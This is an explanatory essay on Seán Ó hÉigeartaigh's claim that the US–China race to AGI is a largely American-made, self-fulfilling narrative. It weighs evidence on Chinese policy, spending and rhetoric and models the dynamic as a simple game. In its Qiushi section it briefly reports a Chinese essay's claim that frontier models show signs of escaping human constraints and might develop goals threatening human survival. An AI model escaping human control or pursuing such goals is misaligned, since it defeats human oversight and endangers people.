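# The US–China AI race as a self-fulfilling fiction: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique and the replies to it

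## What is the AI race narrative, and why does Ó hÉigeartaigh call it a fiction?

The AI race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to build the most advanced artificial intelligence first, and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. American politicians, executives and policy researchers have told versions of it since about 2017, and it is now much of the case for US policy on chips, military AI and the regulation of AI companies. In a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that Americans mostly created the narrative, that it misdescribes what China is trying to do, and that belief in it could start the race it describes.

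Three terms are central to the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of the most competent humans, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) refers to systems that can automate most of the tasks people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals.

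Those who think AGI will settle the balance of power argue that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, progress will no longer depend on the supply of human experts, and each improved system will help build the next. Whoever crosses that threshold first would keep pulling further ahead, so even a small lead would become impossible to close. The leader would then use its AI to develop cyberattacks that cripple an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. It could then force every other AI programme to stop. Amadori and colleagues call this the "dominance doctrine". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, contrast it with the usual pattern in the economics of technology, in which rivals imitate and invest until early advantages wear away. Which pattern AGI would follow is an open question.

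### One word, three claims

People who say "race" may mean at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The mildest claim is that American and Chinese companies and armed forces compete over AI, as they do over most useful technologies. Ó hÉigeartaigh has never denied this. His slides on racing and cooperation, *AGI* (2019), list contests over research talent, business applications, emerging markets and military uses, and describe them as many different competitions. Ordinary rivalry has no finish line. A company that comes second loses sales and a country loses some influence, but both carry on. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of cars, noting that no part of US automobile policy aims at winning a "car race" against China.

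A race to AGI is a narrower idea, in which each side is trying to reach that one milestone before the other. Budgets, plans and orders can count as evidence for or against such a race, because the claim is about what each side is trying to do. It leaves open what happens afterwards, and the losing country could catch up a year later.

The strongest version of the narrative adds that whoever arrives first will dominate permanently. The EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference entry on a site for the effective altruism movement, calls the structure "winner-take-all". Only this version makes second place intolerable and could justify taking grave risks to come first.

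Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique is aimed at the race to AGI and, above all, at the race for permanent dominance. Evidence that Chinese firms compete fiercely with American ones does not refute him, though his critics sometimes present it as a refutation. He also saw that the different meanings of "race" could reinforce each other. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he predicted that some people would push their country to win superintelligence and a lasting advantage over everyone else. Others would consider such prospects a fantasy but back some of the same measures to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology. He thought this mismatch was dangerous in itself. Mutually assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could annihilate the other, might not have kept the peace if officials within each country had held wildly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could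 do.

Some like-minded critics, writing for the legal site Lawfare, reject the race metaphor more broadly. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, because military AI means continually accumulating dangerous capabilities, and that AI knowledge leaks too fast to fit the usual picture of a race. Their position is stronger than Ó hÉigeartaigh's, and his argument does not depend on it.

### The argument of "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

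The paper circulated in 2025 and became the third chapter of Rangeley and Fairfax's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a collection published by Springer. Its central point is that a race requires at least two competitors who are trying to win. In the strong narrative, China is the second competitor. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that people in China mostly do not frame AI development this way, so the story of a US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date ...".

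By "fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh means the account of who is racing, and he does not dismiss superintelligence itself as a fantasy. He laid out the assumptions behind the strong scenario, beginning with AI that speeds up AI research and ending with a lead that its holder can keep or widen indefinitely, and he called it plausible that AI development will at some point undergo such a "phase change". This concession is awkward for his argument, because a government that came to believe such a lead was possible would have a strong reason to start racing. His warning that the narrative could become self-fulfilling depends on that incentive.

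Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the narrative of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if only Americans tell this story, it could still be true, since a government racing in secret would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Rendall and colleagues agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh but leave room for this possibility, writing that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They add that the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared at anything like the same level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that a race to AGI is under way, but both philosophers co-wrote the article with Rendall, so the two works are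 not really independent evidence.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that many of the narrative's prominent promoters stand to benefit from it directly, through investment, looser regulation and influence, and that some use the threat of Chinese dominance to push recommendations that would profit themselves. He did think that a race to AGI exists, but between "predominantly US-headquartered companies" competing with each other. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) has the same thesis in its headline. The word "predominantly" is accurate, since Amadori and colleagues count the Chinese company Alibaba among the established firms that have declared AGI as an aim.

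The last step explains the word "dangerous" in the title. If Americans act on the false belief that China is racing, China may conclude that it has to race, which would make the belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction." He expected racing to cause harm because the pressure to be first encourages developers to cut corners and put speed before security.

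Seven years earlier, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had already separated the dangers of race talk from the dangers of an actual race. The risks they considered included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. Race talk can do damage even without a race, because a laboratory that believes its rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on testing whether or not the rival exists. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) adopted the distinction and concluded that a race makes precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Contrary to Ó hÉigeartaigh's later critique, it also held that an AI race had long been under way in practice.

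In their 2018 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh allowed that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", and cited China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership as an example. By 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the narrative a fiction. This may be partly because the 2018 paper discussed a contest for strategic advantage, which is a looser idea than the contest for global dominance he discussed in 2025.

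### Who told the story, and what they stood to gain

Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote a history of the narrative with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Their paper, "When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), traces how technology companies used the supposed race to win policies they wanted. Liu retold this history for general readers in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer. Liu co-wrote the paper and Hashim edits Transformer, so the article is not independent confirmation of the paper's account. Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist.

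In 2017, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan alarmed American defence circles. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that compared the moment to the space race. Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who studies the origins of the narrative, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Americans treated the plan as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Siegel reads the plan instead as a wish list from a country that saw itself as the underdog. Translation was part of the trouble, because Chinese has no articles, so it was partly up to the translator whether China wanted to be "the" leading AI power or "a" leading one.

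Still, the alarm had some basis. The plan refers to building China's "first-mover advantage", and Ó hÉigeartaigh put that phrase on one of his slides in 2019.

Private interests quickly adopted the theme. According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

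Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning about China concerned ordinary commercial rivalry rather than AGI. Senators had called in the head of Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. With his company facing regulation, Zuckerberg warned them that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

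Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did more than either to bring the theme into government. According to Siegel, he was already on a Pentagon advisory board when, in late 2017, he began warning forcefully in public about China's progress. He proposed and then chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose final report in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Siegel credits the commission with introducing competitive language to policymakers, but does not attribute the narrative to one or two people. A trade war had already soured relations, and many people were making claims about AI and China at the time.

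Some of the warnings about losing the AI race came from companies that sell to the military. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a firm that prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Liu puts Palantir's defence contracts at up to $10 billion and reports a $249 million deal for Scale AI in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies had a great deal to gain, but these figures don't show how much of the money resulted from the rhetoric, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

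During these years the race increasingly came to mean a race to AGI. Paul Triolo writes in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about what China might do if it reached AGI first. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Liu traces that policy partly to officials and researchers who expected AGI soon and thought the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance. In 2024, essays by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, brought the idea to a wide readership. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that by Liu's account now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres.

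The race narrative entered official language in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI and acquiring it, as *Against racing to AGI* and Rendall and colleagues both record. The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*: "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code printed below it linked to a letter with a five-point plan. OpenAI's submission to the new administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every policy the company proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data.

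The goal of the race then changed again. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy there, said that winning the race meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack", a goal about market share. The Wire China noted the same combination of doubts about superintelligence and zero-sum talk about China. This is close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted. Officials who did not believe in the strong version of the race narrative kept using its vocabulary and kept some of its urgency.

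### What a motive proves

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race narrative a fiction because, he argues, China is not racing. Altman, Wang and Schmidt stood to gain from the narrative. That does not show it is false, but if it is, their interests help to explain how it spread so far.

It also does not show that the promoters were lying. Liu grants that some of them are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Rendall and colleagues think that some probably believe what they say while others may be inflating the threat. Aschenbrenner's fund fits either reading, since people also invest in what they sincerely expect. The promoters' interests also differ. Nvidia and Anthropic both invoke American leadership in AI but favor incompatible ways of securing it. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic wants to keep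 advanced chips out of China.

Many people who use this language have no product to sell. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said that America has to beat China in the AI race; Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China"; and Joe Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Politicians are not disinterested, since they have donors and voters to please, but profit alone doesn't explain why they spread the story. Their agreement is still weak evidence that the race is real, because they may have learned of it from people who profit from the story.

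A speaker's motives affect how far to trust them. Rendall and colleagues liken the technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged access to information and a narrow interest in competitive policies, and that exaggerated foreign threats. When a claim rests on an interested party's word, as Altman's reported claim about a Chinese AGI project did, listeners have good reason to ask for independent evidence before funding anything. The speaker's interests hardly matter if anyone can check the claim. For example, China did set itself a goal for 2030, regardless of who quotes it or why.

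The same standard applies to the critics. Coefficient Giving works on catastrophic risks, so an article blaming race talk for weakening safety rules suits it as a funder. But Liu also names the foundation, under its old name, as a backer of two of the institutions that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China, and Liu can hardly have written that to please it.

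## Is China racing to AGI?

Outsiders can check much of what Ó hÉigeartaigh claims about China. If the Chinese state were leading a race to AGI, its leaders would probably name AGI as a goal, concentrate computing power on a few projects, and spend on the scale of the American laboratories. None of these signs is decisive alone. A government can announce a goal and then neglect it, or want AGI badly but have too few chips to spend much on it. It might also hide the work, as the United States did with the original Manhattan Project.

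### Declared goals

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argued in a 2025 article for The Wire China against the claim that China is racing to AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and saw current methods as promising but likely to fall short. It was unclear whether the top leaders even wanted AGI, as Americans usually define it, and they had not made it a national target. The leaders did want economic growth that depended less on cheap exports, and they expected adopting AI to help.

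China's main policy document on AI, *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), fits this account. In the document, usually called AI+, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry and part of society by 2035. Its main numerical targets, according to CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), are adoption rates for smart terminals of over 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Liu, writing in Transformer, found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the document. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly aims to have three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing and specialised models for every industrial sector.

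The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI. Liu quotes its promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" and takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. The plan's language on chips is much stronger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution writes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that the leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to break through US export controls, above all in semiconductors. He describes the resulting chip programme as "Manhattan Project-like". So Beijing does mobilise the country behind a technology when it considers the need urgent, and has been fairly open about doing so, but it has not written about AGI in that way.

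The most detailed case on the other side is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), by Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Johnson traces official interest in AGI through local governments. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. In 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI. In April 2025 Shanghai named five branches of AGI research to support, and Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

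Johnson also argues that Beijing treats adoption and frontier research as parts of one strategy, so a plan full of adoption targets is not evidence that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. This is a fair objection to how Ó hÉigeartaigh's side uses AI+, but Johnson's reading of AI+ also goes well beyond its text. The State Council called for widespread use of foundation models and AI agents. Johnson concludes that it "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark, although none of the passages quoted from the document contains the term. Xi was also speaking about AI in general.

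Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, means something closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Liu finds it less loaded than the English term and thinks it implies broad application across society. An official who uses it may mean a machine that can match a human mind, or only a model that is useful for many jobs. Johnson's article illustrates the ambiguity. It quotes a phrase from the 2017 plan that contains these six characters, but later says that policy in those years stopped short of naming AGI.

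Some Chinese sources are less ambiguous. BIGAI was assigned to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is AGI in the English sense. In January 2026 the party newspaper, People's Daily, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"), a conversation between a commentator, Peng Fei, and a researcher, Zeng Yi (Peng and Zeng 2026). Peng began by remarking on how enthusiastically people discuss 通用人工智能, and then turned to superintelligence. The term is unlikely to mean just a versatile chatbot in that context.

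Chinese public bodies have been paying for AGI research since at least 2020, so the state has some interest in it. But the documents contain no national programme with a deadline, and no statement that China must reach AGI before the United States.

### Computing power and money

Liu reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Liu considers such centralisation necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI on the Silicon Valley model. The closest exception is a set of 2023 measures by the city of Beijing, which, as Johnson notes, called for pooling computing power across several cloud providers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe national policies to increase the supply of computing power and data for both large and small firms. These policies spread computing power across firms rather than centralising it.

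This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence against a race, because a state could also race by backing several competing companies. The US government has not pooled American companies' chips either, and Ó hÉigeartaigh has no doubt that those companies are racing.

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, an average of about $160 billion each, or roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure. Among younger companies, Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, by Liu's figures. Not all of this money goes towards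 AGI on either side, but no plausible adjustment for that would close the gap.

State finance narrows the gap somewhat. China has a new $138 billion national fund to guide venture capital, and the State Council promised stronger fiscal support and a larger role for state capital in its AI+ policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. But the fund serves many technologies, and the AI target Chan singles out is robotics.

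Low spending reveals less about intentions than it seems to. US export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips, and they have far less capital than US companies. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that under these conditions it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. If that is why they hold back, they might spend much more once chips became plentiful.

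### Other races

Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, and that China's AI industry is mostly running several different races. One is for efficiency. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on mixtures of experts, which activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Another race is for adoption. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and adapt the models. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A third race is in robotics. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, said it made more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, and carmakers including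 Xiaomi and NIO are trying humanoids on their assembly lines.

This is a convincing description of where the effort goes, and Chan is not one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. It is weaker evidence that the effort leads away from AGI. A laboratory with few chips would also want efficiency gains if it were trying to reach AGI, because they would give it a stronger model. Robotics could also be part of such an attempt. Zhu Songchun, who directs BIGAI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both hold that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Someone who believes that would regard a robotics programme as AGI research. American analysts raised a similar possibility in 2021, when Hannas and Chang's *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* described a state-backed plan to gain a first-mover advantage by modelling human cognition.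 If China were pursuing AGI by a different route, counting its chips and large language models would underestimate the attempt.

Most robots on assembly lines have a simpler explanation, of course. China makes a great many things and its workforce is ageing.

### What the companies want, and how close they are

Chinese executives have spoken much more openly than officials. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) described this as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelised for superintelligence. According to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), an October NBC News article about the speech challenged the common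 belief that China cares only about practical applications.

Such talk has since spread. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is an obvious exception.

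Johnson makes a large inference in treating Wu's speech as a sign of what the party-state thinks. Anyone who discounts Sam Altman's statements because OpenAI wants investment should also discount Wu's, because his company sells cloud computing and superintelligence would need a lot of it. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the real race is mostly between American companies becomes harder to support each time a Chinese laboratory announces that it aims to build superintelligence.

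The Chinese laboratories are also close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026.

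The three-month figure depends on when the lag is measured. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka also compared only publicly available models, and American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Even an exact figure would measure only what Chinese laboratories can do, not what they or their government are trying to do. A company can stay three months behind without any plan to be first. Chan attributes the small gap to some mixture of efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so only works if somebody else is ahead. A large gap would not prove a lack of ambition either, since a country can race and lose. The gap still matters because China would start from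 close behind if Beijing did decide to race.

### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

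One can read the essay as a sign that the party now takes both superintelligence and the incentive to race seriously. The text shows some ambition. Qing Yuan wants to give industry reasonable room to experiment, does not call for slowing down, and ends with an appeal to master AI like a swift horse and ride the crest of the wave.

Yet Qing Yuan drew a different conclusion from Aschenbrenner. In Washington the same premise has usually been a reason to hurry, but the essay presents the explosion as a danger that no country can manage alone. Qing Yuan calls for red lines and for AI to remain under human control at all times. The essay contains nothing about a lasting advantage for whoever arrives first.

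The essay reads more naturally as a warning than as a statement of ambition, but I would not conclude much from either reading. The passage about human survival is a single sentence in a long essay, and it comes after deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan advises beginning cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, which is a slow response to a threat of extinction. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of progress, and the essay may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Two months earlier, China had dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, written that same month, Rapley (2026) held that Beijing did not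 intend to slow its own progress because of such fears. China could refuse to slow down because it is racing to AGI, but also because it wants better factories.

### What has aged since 2025

Some of the claims about China that supported Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique in 2025 now need qualifying. AI+ did not mention AGI, but the five-year plan has since included general AI, though only as something to explore. The party's theory journal has also discussed an intelligence explosion, which makes advisers' doubts about imminent AGI weaker evidence of official thinking. In September 2025 it was new for a large Chinese company to talk about superintelligence, but by late 2026 laboratory leaders were openly discussing AI that trains itself.

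The claims about what the state is doing have held up better, because Chinese policy has moved towards the race narrative more slowly than Chinese rhetoric has. In April 2026 Chan told a congressional hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI. No evidence has emerged of a national deadline for AGI, a pooled national supply of chips or a budget on the American scale.

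### No public evidence, or no race?

The remaining possibility is that China is racing in secret. Chinese laboratories publish their model weights and detailed technical reports, which they would be unlikely to do if they were in a secret race. But a hidden government project could exist alongside them, and it would not appear in a five-year plan.

The journalist Garrison Lovely and one of his readers argued over this problem in November 2024, after the congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report and found nothing to support that claim. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, all in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely also found basic mistakes, including references to a nonexistent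 "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a model. He thought the 2017 plan's target for the size of China's AI industry in 2030 looked like ordinary industrial growth, since it was less than a quarter of one forecast for the world market.

The reader objected that a public statement from 2017 was irrelevant to what China's leaders privately thought in 2024, because almost everyone had changed their minds about AI in between. If Beijing had adopted a secret policy of racing, the reader argued, it had probably done so recently. The reader doubted that China was racing, but thought Lovely's evidence could not show that it wasn't. Lovely had never claimed to prove this, and replied that the commission's failure to find evidence of racing was itself fairly convincing.

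The reader was right about the 2017 plan. Lovely's reply has some force, because the commission had every reason to publish any good evidence it had. But Lovely had just shown that the commission's work on AI was careless, so its failure to find such evidence is not very informative. Liu and Chan's later work is better evidence because they examined Chinese policy and spending directly.

Even so, Ó hÉigeartaigh's supporters can justifiably claim only that there is no public evidence of a race, not that there is no race. How strongly the lack of evidence counts against a race depends on the kind of race. A project large enough to rival the American laboratories would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which China is short of, so its absence from the public record after several years is a good reason to think it does not exist. But a recent Politburo decision to race, or a small preparatory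 programme, might leave no public trace.

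## Can the narrative make itself true and block cooperation on safety?

Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that American policy might lead China to race even if it is not racing today. In the security dilemma he fears, American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing, so they cut off its chips, spend more on their own AI and announce that they intend to win. Beijing sees a rival trying to secure permanent superiority and responds by building up its own AI. Washington then takes the build-up as proof that China was racing all along.

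Rendall and colleagues write that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Ó hÉigeartaigh's university, goes further, warning that the accuracy of the arms-race framing matters less than its ability to become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the anthology and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, accepts that nations will compete over AI. But in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she wrote that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race "will react accordingly". Since nobody knows where the finish line is, she argues, their only rule will be never to slow down or help anyone else speed up.

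Harding would prefer policymakers to think of the Space Race, in which diplomacy turned a rivalry into a framework of rules. The comparison is a good one, but it also counts against the gloomier versions of the argument that a race narrative blocks cooperation, because the Americans and Soviets reached agreements even though they were racing.

The anthology argues mostly from history and analogy. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) offers something closer to evidence by comparing how American officials, Chinese state media and online commentators in both countries discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek after it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia designed to sell in China under US export controls. A House committee treated DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls leaked and should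 be tightened. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold China back, and that sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate. Each side took DeepSeek's use of the same chip as confirmation of its own view. This is how the last step of the loop is supposed to work, but a study of what people said about DeepSeek cannot show that either government changed its policy as a result.

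There is some evidence for the first step too. Amadori and colleagues quote two Axios reporters who said that Joe Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt in private" about China and calculated every move to keep it from getting ahead in AI. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the dominant view in US politics as a wish to preserve a general technological advantage, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. US officials would probably have adopted some of the policies that alarm Beijing even if they had never heard of AGI.

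### When a false belief changes the outcome

A simple game shows when a story about a rival can start a race. The numbers are illustrative and show what one country gets, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 2 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds.

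If American leaders think China is 80% likely to hold back, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they hold back. If they then lower their estimate to 50% because of a story about Chinese ambitions, restraint is worth 2.0 and racing 2.5, so they race, even though China has done nothing differently. Once China sees the United States racing, holding back is worth 0 and racing 2, so it races as well. Each country ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back. Neither can do better by stopping alone, so finding out that the original story was false would not be enough to end the race.

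If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back, whatever the value of *p*. Even if American leaders were certain that China would hold back, they would get 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so they would race with or without the story.

The claim that the narrative is self-fulfilling therefore depends on the payoffs. The trust required for cooperation rises steeply between these two cases. If the reward for racing alone is 3.5, the United States would have to be more than 80% confident that China would hold back.

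Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. The second is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) argue that AI competition is a stag hunt, because one country's use of a model need not stop another from using it, and both would gain from trade and from avoiding an escalation that neither wants. That is plausible for commerce and crisis management, but much less so for a decisive strategic advantage, which two countries cannot both have. Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that such an advantage might be possible, so he cannot simply assume that the competition is a stag hunt.

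The race narrative can also change what people believe the payoffs are. Someone convinced that the winner will dominate permanently will want to race even after learning that China is not racing.

### How China responded to the chip controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US imposed AI controls. Its government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the Biden administration's sweeping restrictions. The controls cannot have created the goal, but they may have made it more urgent. The five-year plan of March 2026, which calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, came more than three years after the controls began, though the timing alone proves little. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) agree that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. They would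 have reason to say so even if it were false, because it is an argument for lifting the curbs.

A later reversal in American policy offers a rough test of whether the controls were the main reason for doing without American chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 processor, a more powerful chip than Beijing had previously been allowed, subject to a 25% fee. If the controls were the main reason, Chinese buyers should have come back. Eleven months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chips, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

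Perhaps Beijing had always wanted self-sufficiency and would have pursued it without the controls, or perhaps Beijing learned from the controls that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, and still believed this after the restriction ended. Weak sales are consistent with both explanations, but only the second supports the claim that the narrative is self-fulfilling.

Even if the second explanation is right, making chips is not the same as racing to AGI. Chips also go into cars, phones and factory equipment, and a country that has lost access to foreign chips has good reason to make its own. So if the controls did provoke a response, it was not the race the narrative describes. American officials could easily mistake the response for a race, because China would also need a large domestic supply of advanced chips to race.

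Although the controls give Beijing a stronger motive to race, they may also weaken the loop by making Beijing less able to do so. Babic and Wong report that Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, argues the controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking.

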